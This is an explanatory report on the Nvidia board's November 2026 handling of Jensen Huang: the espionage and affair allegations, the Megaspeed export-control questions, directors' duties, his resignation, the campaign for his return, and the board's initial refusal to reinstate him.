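# The Nvidia board's reversal on Jensen Huang's return as chief executive, November 2026

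## Nvidia's board and the allegations about Jensen Huang, to November 10

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors on which most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and led it for 33 years. The board of directors first took a public position on November 8, 2026, when it declared its confidence in him. He resigned days later, amid reports of an affair with a customer's executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of working for China. On November 17 Nvidia's chairman told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. On November 23 the company announced that the directors had voted unanimously to bring him back as president, chief executive and director. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes the time between his departure and his return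 as eleven days of disorder.

Huang and two fellow engineers started Nvidia to make a faster graphics chip for video games. Graphics processors perform many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network requires much the same kind of computation, so chips built for games came to be used for AI. Nvidia's chips now power many of the data centers where companies train and run AI models (Yamat, *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy*, 2026). In the quarter it reported on November 17, Nvidia took in around $116 billion, double the amount a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026).

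### Export controls and Megaspeed

US officials have worried that the same chips would help China develop new weapons, surveil dissidents and take the lead in AI, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 New York Times article reposted by World Trade Scanner. The Biden and Trump administrations have both used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other destinations. The controls are meant to keep other countries from overtaking the United States in AI, according to The National (2026).

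Huang lobbied to loosen these limits. In January 2026 he persuaded Trump to clear the way for sales of advanced chips to China, in a deal that gave the US government 25 percent of the profits, according to ABC News' *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). In May Semafor reported that Nvidia had not yet sold China a single H200, the chip Trump had approved. Still, the deal shows how close Huang was to the president on rules his own company had to obey. ABC News adds that Trump personally owned Nvidia shares.

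Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, is suspected of evading US export controls by passing chips on to users in China. Yamat reports that The New York Times put its purchases at more than $4.8 billion over two years. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had Third Affair; Nvidia Exit Caps Week of Scandal*, recounts that the research group C4ADS counted $4.6 billion from 2023 to 2025 and described an alleged operation to route the chips to blacklisted Chinese users. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) also raises the question of whether the company is a front for the Chinese government. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it complies with US export controls.

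Accounts of the official inquiries into Megaspeed differ. The Straits Times describes the company as under US investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but Tangermann (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang’s Extramarital Affairs Are Multiplying* that the Justice Department abruptly shut down a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed in 2025. Both may be right if a separate or later inquiry is under way. Singapore's police told the Times in 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for breaches of local law, but did not say which.

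### The board and its duties

Nvidia incorporated in California in April 1993 and reincorporated in Delaware in April 1998, according to its annual reports, so Delaware law governs its directors' powers and duties. Shareholders elect the directors, who oversee the company and can appoint or remove the chief executive. Huang was the largest individual shareholder, but his stake was far too small to give him control, so he depended on the board's support to keep his job.

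The directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders when they exercise that power. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act for the company's benefit, not their own or a friend's (the duty of loyalty). Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, told Huamani and Chan that the board's duty is to represent shareholders, not the chief executive.

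Courts seldom second-guess directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or barely looked at the facts. Shareholders did so in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without properly studying the price. But in 2006 the same court sided with the directors of the Walt Disney Company, who had hired Michael Ovitz as president and let him leave after 14 months with about $130 million.

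The Disney case is closer to Nvidia's. Hiring and dismissing executives is ordinary board business, and the rule covers a decision to take a chief executive back as well as a decision to let him go. It doesn't forbid directors to change their minds within six days. A court would look at how they reached each decision and whether they were free to make it.

Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have also expected directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law, and directors who knowingly ignore warning signs breach their duty of loyalty. Nvidia is subject to export controls, so a report that Chinese intelligence had gotten close to its chief executive through a major customer is hard to see as anything but a warning sign. The board therefore had little choice but to open an inquiry, though it could choose what to say about Huang in the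 meantime.

The directors' freedom to judge Huang depended partly on their independence. Nvidia's shares trade on Nasdaq, which requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent. An independent director is not an executive and has no tie to the company that would compromise their judgment. Nasdaq's rules automatically disqualify people with certain ties, such as a job at the company within the past three years. The board decides whether any other relationship would interfere with a director's judgment. The rules don't limit how long an independent director can serve.

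Huamani and Chan count ten directors at the vote on November 23. Huang had held a further seat until he resigned.

| Director | Joined the board | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Venture capitalist and early investor in Nvidia |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Former chief executive of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software |
| Mark Stevens | 1993 | Venture capitalist and early investor in Nvidia |
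| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Former chief financial officer of Synopsys |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former chief marketing officer of the National Football League |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former chief digital officer of the drugmaker Eli Lilly |
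| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former president of Taco Bell International |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | July 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs |

By November 2026 these ten had served for an average of about 16 years. Coxe, Stevens, Jones and Seawell had sat with Huang since the 1990s, and of the other six, only Hudson had served for more than seven years. Coxe and Stevens had invested in the company when it was new, Coxe as a managing director of Sutter Hill Ventures, the firm that Nvidia's *Board of Directors* lists beside his name. Jones and Seawell had run one of Nvidia's suppliers. Among the six newer directors, only Neal had a comparable link to the company.

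Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve no more than eight years and that those who stay longer stop being independent. Five of Nvidia's ten directors had served longer than that. Her limit is a standard of good practice, stricter than anything in the exchange's rules. Long service does not prove that a director will side with the chief executive, since the four veterans joined the rest in accepting Huang's resignation. Neal's position better illustrates how the formal definition of independence works. His firm has long acted for Nvidia, and he has advised the company on governance. The board still designated him its lead independent director, which made him the senior outside figure on a board that had no chair until November 12.

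### The press reports

In its first report, on October 29, The New York Times wrote that US intelligence officials had determined that a Megaspeed executive who had developed a "close relationship" with Huang was funneling information to Beijing. The newspaper said the officials had briefed Trump, who took no action. Nvidia denied the report. The company told ABC News that Huang talks with thousands of customer executives every year and that his dealings with this one were "not unusual or unexpected." China's foreign ministry called the reports baseless.

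On November 6 the Times described a memo that had circulated among Trump administration officials in the spring (Gooding, 2026, *Nvidia investigates Chinese Spy Claims after CEO Jensen Huang admits affair*). According to the memo, the executive was working for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. By the next day the Financial Times had reported that the relationship was romantic. Tom's Hardware repeated that report in *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy*, a headline far more certain than the evidence.

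US officials disagreed about the evidence. *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, names Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, as the memo's author. He interpreted the evidence to mean that the ministry had recruited the executive, potentially as an asset, meaning someone who helps an intelligence service without being one of its officers. The FBI has since assessed that the intelligence does not show that she is an officer or an asset. The CIA found no clear sign that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but left open the possibility that new evidence could emerge. It attributed her contact with the ministry to Chinese law, which requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence authorities.

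The officials agreed on the underlying facts, including her contact with people associated with the ministry, but disagreed about what those facts meant. Some thought the contact itself was a sign of cooperation. Hanson cites a CNN report of November 12 in which several sources said that the intelligence did not prove spying, while one described intercepted communications suggesting that somebody close to Huang and Nvidia was a source for Chinese intelligence. According to AsiaOne, many officials considered the alleged diversion of chips through Megaspeed a greater threat to national security than the affair. These doubts and distinctions became public only after the board had accepted Huang's resignation, and on November 8 the directors faced the accusation without these qualifications.

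The other allegation, which did not involve China, was that Huang had also had a relationship with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to him. The New York Times reported it on November 11. The Business Times' *Jensen Huang said to have had relationship with Nvidia executive* (2026), a reprint of that article, attributes the claim to five unnamed people who had worked at the company. Huang would not discuss the matter when the New York Times called him, and the executive did not respond.

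If true, the report raised a question under Nvidia's code of conduct, which covers both staff and executives. Tangermann writes that the code strictly forbids such a relationship. The Business Times quotes softer wording, which tells employees to "avoid situations where our actions create conflict" and includes personal relationships among the examples. Under that wording, a relationship between a chief executive and a subordinate looks like a conflict of interest that the company ought to examine, but it is not banned outright. The code also commits Nvidia to investigate reports of misconduct promptly, with no exception for the chief executive.

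### Huang's email and the board's first position

Huang made his first public admission on Sunday, November 8, in an email to staff that Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. "I was unfaithful to my wife," he wrote. He apologized to his family, colleagues, the board, partners and shareholders, and said he had fallen short of his responsibility to be worthy of their trust. He named nobody, did not say whether there had been one relationship or several, and did not mention Megaspeed or any subordinate. He admitted nothing about espionage, but referred to "the national security concerns raised in news reports" and promised to cooperate with the board's investigation.

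The link between that confession and the Megaspeed executive comes from Yamat's report that Huang had acknowledged to the board that he had been intimate with the businesswoman the Times had written about. That is much more than he told his staff, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement nine days earlier, which had presented the two as a chief executive and a customer. Even so, he is reported to have admitted only to an affair. Huang did not say, in either the email or the reported conversation with the directors, that she was a spy, that he had suspected it, or that he had given her anything of value to China.

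The board also issued a statement that day, announcing an independent investigation, under a committee of independent directors, into the reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. In the text Nvidia published, the board wrote that it had "no reason to believe" that either national security or company secrets had suffered, and that it "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team." Huang was to remain chief executive during the investigation. A company spokesperson said the day's news would not slow Nvidia.

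The assurance about secrets was worded more carefully than the other. The directors could say they had no reason to believe something without having investigated it, and they were only then arranging an inquiry. They said press reports had prompted the inquiry and cited no information from the government. AsiaOne later reported that intelligence agencies had shared their reports only with cabinet officials, not even with Congress.

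The directors attached no condition to their expression of confidence, which they gave before the investigation had begun and in the name of a board on which Huang still sat. They described him as the target of an intelligence effort, which cast him as the injured party, and did not mention the affair or the code of conduct. Some of them seem to have been less confident in private. AsiaOne, citing two people familiar with the conversations, reported that news of the memo had caused uproar among board members, who questioned whether Huang knew that the person he was having an affair with was passing information to China.

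The board still had business reasons to stand by Huang. About 60 people reported directly to him and he had no obvious successor, according to The Business Times. Removing him at once would have left the directors without a ready replacement nine days before they were due to present quarterly results. Keeping him also had a financial cost. By November 11, Nvidia had lost nearly $1 trillion in market value since the first reports, according to *Nvidia sinks after report implicates CEO Jensen Huang in 2nd affair* (Mills and Bomey, 2026).

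## The resignation and the campaign for Huang's return, November 11 to 16

Before the stock market opened on Thursday, November 12, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, "effective immediately." The board had publicly expressed confidence in him three days earlier. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, agreed to serve as interim chief executive while keeping her finance post. The directors appointed Harvey Jones, one of the four veterans from the 1990s, as the board's first chair and began searching inside and outside the company for a permanent successor.

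The directors did not explain why Huang had left. In the release they thanked him for "immeasurable contributions" to the company and the industry and mentioned neither the affair nor the foreign-intelligence investigation. Jones said the board had "full confidence in Colette and the leadership team," similar to what the directors had written about Huang and his team on Sunday.

Nvidia reported the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the same morning on a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to disclose major events. secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the filing, lists it as received at 8:52 a.m. Eastern time and dates the board's acceptance of the resignation to November 11. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) takes the same date from the filing.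 Huang had therefore already left when the public learned of his resignation. Nvidia announced his reinstatement on November 23, 12 days after the board accepted his resignation and 11 days after the resignation was announced. Accounts of the affair use both figures for the length of his absence.

SEC rules did not require a fuller explanation. When a chief executive resigns, the company must disclose the resignation and its date. It must describe the circumstances only if a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or is removed for cause. Nvidia did not describe any circumstances, so it presumably judged that neither condition applied to Huang.

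### What changed after November 8

The directors' change of mind became public through the press. On Wednesday, November 11, The New York Times reported a relationship between Huang and a subordinate. The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to oust him, and a separate source told Reuters that the directors were meeting, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report*. The Financial Times added that they met late that day to consider removing him. At about 3 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting*, still had no decision to report. If the date in the filing is right, the board had accepted the resignation by then and was waiting until morning to announce it.

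Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said the alleged relationship with a subordinate made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position," according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). The remark plausibly explains what the second report changed. The directors had presented the other affair as something a foreign intelligence service did to Huang, but they could not present a relationship with a subordinate that way. Such a relationship fell under Nvidia's own code of conduct, and the directors did not need an intelligence agency to determine whether it had happened.

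Huang's departure may already have been under discussion when The New York Times published its story about the subordinate. The Times, citing two people briefed on the call, reported that Trump had urged Huang to stay. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation* (2026) places that call one day before the board acted, which would be November 10, before the story appeared. The Times had called Huang for comment, so he and the directors may have known the story was coming.

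At the same time, Nvidia and Huang also faced a shareholder lawsuit over the affair, and House committee chairs had asked Huang to attend a closed-door session and wanted his answer by November 11. On November 10 the independent directors issued a statement in their own name, although two days earlier they had spoken as part of a board that included Huang. This doesn't prove what moved the directors, but it makes a single newspaper story a less likely cause.

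Huang most likely resigned because the directors would otherwise have dismissed him. Two sources confirmed to CBS News on Wednesday night that the board had been preparing to oust him (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce*). Mills (2026), in *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*, also mentions reports of an emergency board meeting on whether to remove him. The Straits Times describes him as "apparently ousted by the board." These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and Jones, speaking to investors on November 17, referred only to a resignation that the board had accepted. Still, several news organizations had sources for the plan before the announcement, and Huang resigned on the night of the meeting, which fits such a plan well.

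By resigning, Huang gave the directors a more complete separation than they could have achieved alone. They could dismiss him as chief executive, but under Delaware law they could not ordinarily remove him from the board, because that power belongs to the shareholders. Only his resignation could vacate the seat at once. It also meant the directors did not have to state grounds for a dismissal, so they had no published finding of misconduct to withdraw when they took him back.

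### The interim leadership

Kress took over five days before Nvidia was due to report its quarterly results. She had worked under Huang for 13 years, after nearly 25 years in finance at companies including Cisco and Microsoft. Jones, Huang's other temporary replacement, had sat on the board with him for 33 years. In the release, Kress promised to build on "the extraordinary foundation Jensen created," and Jones said he expected operations, customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

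Finding a permanent chief executive looked harder. Nvidia had no formal succession plan for Huang's departure, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026), and the board set no timetable for its search. The most likely internal candidates were Kress and Ian Buck, a senior engineer. Ma (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*, also names two outsiders who run chip companies, Lisa Su of AMD and Rene Haas of Arm. The analyst Dan Ives suggested Tim Cook, who had left Apple in September, as a "dark horse."

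The lack of a plan helped Huang. The directors were in effect weighing his return against a search that had just begun, and the longer the search took, the better his return would look to anyone worried about the business.

### The market's reaction

Investors reacted badly to the news at first but regained most of their confidence within hours. Nvidia's shares were already falling before the announcement because traders had read overnight that the board might remove Huang. After the announcement, shortly before trading opened, the shares were down more than 11 percent, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Diva Down*.

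| Time on November 12 (Eastern) | Fall in Nvidia's share price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m., before the announcement | 6.6% | Inquisitr |
| After the announcement, before the open | More than 11% | Tangermann |
| At the open | 12% (NBC News) or 14% (Associated Press) | Inquisitr |
| Around midday | About 4% | Inquisitr |
| At the close | 4.3%, to $166.19 | EconoTimes |

The two figures for the open probably come from slightly different moments in a fast-moving market. The closing price implies that the shares were at about $174 the day before, so a 14 percent fall would have put them at roughly $149. By the close they had regained more than two-thirds of that loss.

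Nvidia's market value still fell below $4 trillion that day for the first time since 2025. Bernstein cut its target price for the shares from $400 to $200. "Jensen is Nvidia, right?" Rasgon said. Before the resignation on Thursday, JPMorgan analysts had warned that national security concerns had raised the risk of tighter limits on direct and indirect shipments to China. That risk came from the scandal and would remain whoever ran the company.

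It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to Huang's exit. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) reports that the shares had been falling since their record in October, amid wider doubts about the value of AI companies. The price on November 12 reflected those doubts and the allegations as well as Huang's departure. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that shareholders needed him, and the rebound is equally weak evidence against that view.

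### The petition and its argument

Huang's supporters almost immediately organized a petition, "Stand with Jensen," an open letter asking the board to bring him back. An early report by Fathima Zahra H, *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang’s return*, listed Musk as a signatory. By Saturday afternoon, November 14, the total had passed 115,000, according to Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026). On Monday, Lilly (2026) reported more than 179,000 in *Call It A Comeback?*.

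These numbers come from the campaign's own website, and nobody had verified them. The campaign also claimed that more than 7,500 signatories were current Nvidia employees, which Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) likewise reports as unverified. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025, so the figure, if true, would be about a fifth of the staff, or less if the company has grown since. Not everyone at Nvidia agreed, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*.

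The best-known signatory was Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla, whose companies buy large quantities of Nvidia's chips. The Korea Times' *Trump backs potential return of Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (2026) also lists Amjad Masad of Replit, which makes AI coding tools, and Tim Sweeney of the games company Epic. The Financial Times reported that Huang had discussed a possible return with people close to him, and one ally told the newspaper that a "war room" of Silicon Valley executives was forming to lobby for it.

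Large shareholders were less visible in the campaign. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) refers to support from "major investors," but the signatories who made the news were executives and founders. This matters because directors answer to shareholders, whose interest in keeping a familiar chief executive differs from a customer's. A fund manager with a few percent of Nvidia would have influenced the board more than many thousands of signatures.

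The organizers wanted Huang reinstated during the independent investigation, or until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure served the company. "We are concerned that Jensen was removed without meaningful due process," they wrote. They also said they had seen no evidence for the allegation that the woman in the case was a spy. TechRadar's *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'* takes its title from a blunter statement of the argument by the campaign.

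The organizers' argument has some merit. The board had promised to keep Huang in office during its investigation, then parted with him three days later, before it could have found much. The organizers were in effect asking the directors to return to their original position. The evidence of espionage was also in dispute, as later reports from inside the government confirmed. Singapore's authorities said on November 12 that they had questioned the Megaspeed executive the year before and found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. But their inquiry concerned the company's business and does not settle whether she worked for Chinese intelligence.

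The argument is weaker as an account of what a board owes its chief executive. Due process protects people against the state, and an executive normally serves for as long as the directors want him. They may lose confidence in him over a conflict of interest or poor judgment without deciding whether somebody else was a spy. The petition's argument that evidence of espionage was missing also did not address the report about the subordinate. Reinstating Huang would have put him back in charge of employees investigators might need to question about him. The board had accepted that difficulty on November 8, but by the time of the petition it had a second allegation to consider.

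### Bessent's case for an outsider

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was the most prominent opponent of a quick return to normal, and he began with Megaspeed rather than the affair. On November 13 he told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the entity list, which names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a license. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, meaning that the decision belonged to Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department.

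Two days later, on Fox News, Bessent called for a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia and said the board should choose a chief executive from outside the company, which would have ruled out Kress and Buck as well as Huang. He asked whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance" with export controls, and whether any failures had begun among junior staff, in middle management or at the top. He also asked whether Nvidia had used shell companies to get around the controls and sell chips to China, and whether it had raised its revenue with "seemingly illicit sales."

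Alongside these remarks, Ma cites a report by The Information that, within two years, Nvidia chips worth $7.5 billion or more had gone to China through Megaspeed and its subsidiary in Malaysia. The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia at only $4.8 billion over two years, so the two estimates cannot both describe the same trade over the same period. Megaspeed denies the allegations and said on November 12 that it had cooperated with the Commerce Department and hired a US law firm to check its export controls.

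Bessent insisted that it did not matter whether the woman was a spy. His charge was that Nvidia might have broken export rules while Huang ran it, and a finding that no spy was involved would not have settled that. The petitioners, however, treated the espionage claim as the charge against Huang and asked for proof. A former federal prosecutor, Christina Clark, told Bloomberg that Nvidia and Huang could face criminal liability if evidence tied him to efforts to help violations along or prevent scrutiny. That possibility gave the directors a reason for caution unrelated to his private life.

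Bessent referred to a "culture of non-compliance at Nvidia" as though it were already established, while saying that the investigation would explain it. He compared Nvidia with a bank, where he said the federal regulator would already have stepped in and "a lot of the executives would be removed." Bank regulators supervise management and can seek the removal of officers, but the Commerce Department enforces export controls chiefly through licenses and penalties and does not oversee Nvidia's management in that way. Bessent was therefore asking Nvidia's directors to do what a regulator would have done in banking.

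Bessent was also in a dispute inside the administration. He had publicly blamed Lutnick's department for leaving Megaspeed off the list, and by November 16 Trump was telling reporters that he had no plans to replace Lutnick. Bessent's criticism of Nvidia may still have been sincere, but the directors could not assume that he spoke for the president.

### Trump's support

Trump had defended Huang from the beginning. On November 9 he confirmed that the FBI was investigating the allegations, called Huang an "honorable man" and predicted that he would "be in good shape" (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In*). According to the Times's account of their call, he also worried that Huang's departure would unsettle the markets.

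After Huang resigned, Trump briefly seemed to accept it. On November 12 he praised Huang's work and wrote that only Tim Cook could replace him, according to Inquisitr. In a radio interview the same day, he called the episode "so sad."

By Monday, November 16, Trump was open to Huang's return. "I would certainly not mind seeing that," he said, according to CNA's *Trump says 'would not mind' Huang being reinstated at Nvidia* (2026). He thought Huang had "learned a big lesson." Political Wire's *Trump Open to Reinstatement of Jensen Huang* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that he also doubted the espionage claim: "I don't know that she was a spy at all." He said he would look into it and might raise it with China's president, Xi Jinping, on his upcoming trip to Asia.

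Trump's remark fell short of a demand, and he would speak more forcefully on November 22 and 23. He had no vote on Nvidia's board, but his administration decided which chips the company could sell to China. A day after his Treasury secretary had called for an outsider, Trump had let the directors know that the White House would not hold Huang's return against them. He was not disinterested, since he owned Nvidia shares and had agreed the January deal on chip sales with Huang himself.

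That same Monday, a source familiar with the matter told Fox News that the directors were not considering bringing Huang back, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Board Rules Out Jensen Huang's Return as CEO* (2026). Nvidia was to present its quarterly results the next day on a call with investors.

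## The board rules out a return, November 17

By Tuesday morning investors had good reason to expect a refusal. On Monday an anonymous person familiar with the board told The Washington Post that "the board is not considering bringing Jensen back," according to Raw Story's *Nvidia torpedoes Trump-backed push to bring back ex-CEO embroiled in spy scandal* (2026). Fox News and Reuters ran similar reports that day, but all three may rely on the same source. On Sunday Dan Ives, the analyst who had suggested Tim Cook, said he saw "no chance" of a comeback "despite pressure from major shareholders," according to Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. If Ives was right about the pressure, large investors were lobbying in private even though few had joined the public campaign.

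Huang offered to return anyway in a post on X that morning, his first public statement since resigning. He admitted "serious mistakes in my personal life" and wrote that he had "created problems for the Board that I deeply regret." He described an "outpouring" of support from employees, investors, business partners and customers. He wrote that if the directors decided his return was best for shareholders, employees, the company "and America," he "would be honored to answer these calls and return as CEO." He again promised to cooperate with their investigation.

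He set no terms and left the decision to the directors. But he published the offer hours before an earnings call, which made it hard for them to say nothing. His mention of America was also pointed, because although the directors had no duty to the country, a company that needs export licenses can't ignore what the US government wants.

Huang may have known that the board was less settled than the press reports suggested. According to Dina (2026), in *‘We’ve got this’*, Semafor reported that day, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that three directors were pushing for his return and that he had spoken with at least one director before the results came out. Kommersant's *Semafor* (2026), summarizing the same report, adds that they discussed his return and that he published his offer soon afterwards.

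Before the call, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was opening a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, and Nvidia announced its new oversight committee. The company filed its results at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its earnings release did not mention Huang's departure or his offer.

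### Jones's statement

Harvey Jones spoke first on the call. He told the analysts that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" following the "disclosure" of personal behavior that was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms." He said the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO." *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Hanson and Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him in the same words. Jones added that the company would take no questions about the resignation or the investigation, and that the board would "communicate further when appropriate."

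Dina notes that this was the first time the board had given a reason. It had not needed to state grounds for dismissing Huang because he had resigned. Jones was giving the board's judgment of Huang's behavior rather than the result of an inquiry, and he did not say what the behavior was or which part of the code it had breached. The word "disclosure" also leaves unclear whether Huang had told the directors himself or they had learned of it from the newspapers, which matters because they would later vouch for his candor.

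The word "voluntarily" fits poorly with the reports that the directors had been preparing to dismiss him, although leaving to avoid dismissal would still count as resigning.

The stated reason also had nothing to do with China. Kahl (2026) stresses in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*, an essay published after the reinstatement, that the directors had excluded Huang for his conduct, not as a security risk. Clearing him of any link to espionage would therefore not have answered the objection Jones raised on the call. Jones mentioned national security only when he described the job awaiting Huang's successor.

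### What he ruled out

Most headlines that evening treated the matter as closed. The Straits Times was more careful, writing that Jones had put a possible reinstatement to rest "for now." His wording supports that reading. "Does not intend" describes the directors' plans on November 17, and they could change those plans later without making his statement false. Jones did not say they would never take Huang back, and he did not name anything that might make them reconsider, such as the end of the investigation. Under US securities law, a statement of intention generally misleads investors only if the speaker does not hold that intention at the time.

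Still, he could have said only that the search was under way. Instead, he rejected an offer that Huang had made in public a few hours earlier. Investors had good reason to think the board had made up its mind, at least until it found a successor or the investigation turned up something new.

Jones said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation, but he did not say that every director opposed reinstatement. His statement is therefore compatible with Semafor's report that three directors wanted Huang back. If all ten directors voted, those three would have needed three more votes for a majority.

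The search for a successor had not gotten far. Jones said the board had hired a search firm and would consider candidates from inside and outside the company, but he gave no deadline. Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief* quotes him as saying that the directors wanted a permanent chief executive "as quickly as possible" but "won't expedite the CEO before finding exactly the right person." He said advanced chip technology and national security were changing Nvidia's market, and the new chief executive would have to "navigate those waters very carefully."

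The board kept insiders in the running, declining to commit to the outsider Scott Bessent had asked for. It also rejected the return that Trump had said he would not mind. This suggests that on November 17 the directors were still making their own decision rather than following either side of the administration. But they had not chosen a successor to Huang. Until they did, Colette Kress had to do two jobs, and the board could abandon the search without breaking a promise to any candidate.

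Nobody on the call questioned the board's refusal to let Huang return. Eight analysts asked questions for about 20 minutes, limited to one each, and none mentioned Huang by name. According to Lichtenberg, none asked about Megaspeed or the reported SEC investigation either. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest, asking about keeping staff and what might change during the transition. Kress replied that employees held "diverse opinions" and that "from a business perspective, it's business as usual." Jones had barred questions about the resignation and the investigation, but an analyst could still have asked whether Huang was eligible for the search.

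### The quarterly results

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data center products accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Gulf News compares the company's figures with analysts' average estimates:

| Measure | Nvidia | Analysts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $115.8 billion | $109.1 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.68 | $2.48 |
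| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | About $130 billion | $125.1 billion |

The Straits Times compares the $2.48 estimate with earnings of $2.70 a share, the figure under standard accounting rules. Analysts usually forecast adjusted earnings, which leave out certain items, so the adjusted figure of $2.68 is probably the better comparison. Nvidia comfortably beat the estimate on both measures.

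The shares rose 5.2 percent in after-hours trading, according to The Straits Times. Lichtenberg puts the rise at nearly 5 percent, to roughly $163, and Gulf News at more than 3 percent, presumably because they checked the price at different times. A price of $163 implies that the shares had closed at about $155 that afternoon, when traders were selling AI stocks generally. They had closed at $166.19 on the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, so the after-hours rise recovered most of what the shares had lost in the three trading days since.

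It is hard to tell from these results whether Nvidia needed Huang, because he ran the company for the whole quarter, which ended on October 25, four days before The New York Times published its first report. Dina's subheading wrongly calls it "the first quarter without him". Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, applies that description to the following quarter, which is more accurate, though Huang was still in charge for its first two and a half weeks.

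The forecasts are somewhat better evidence, because Kress presented them after he had left. She also raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70 percent to 75 percent, which would have been difficult if large customers had been canceling orders. She did so while assuming no revenue from data center computing products in China. Nvidia had sold about $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the reported quarter, but had since stopped shipping them. (The H200 that Trump approved belongs to the Hopper generation.)

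The quarter covered by the $130 billion forecast has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. More importantly, customers were buying chips that Nvidia had developed under Huang, and the company had prepared for growth before the scandal. Its supply commitments had risen to $390 billion from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer. A good forecast five days after his resignation shows that the business did not stall when he left, but not whether Nvidia would design its next generations of chips as well without him or deal as effectively with governments and customers.

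The share price is not useful evidence either, because investors were reacting to the results and forecasts as well as to Jones, and had read the day before that the board would refuse. They did not find the refusal alarming enough to outweigh the good news about sales.

### The arguments over the refusal

The simplest argument for refusing was that rules should apply to everyone. "No one is above company policy, even the CEO," Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Newsweek. *Jensen Huang Is Trying to Seize Back Control of Nvidia* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Financial Times interview in which an ally of Huang involved in the lobbying conceded that "having an affair with a subordinate is a fireable offense." A board may dismiss an executive for such an offense but does not have to, so the concession did not settle what Nvidia's directors should do.

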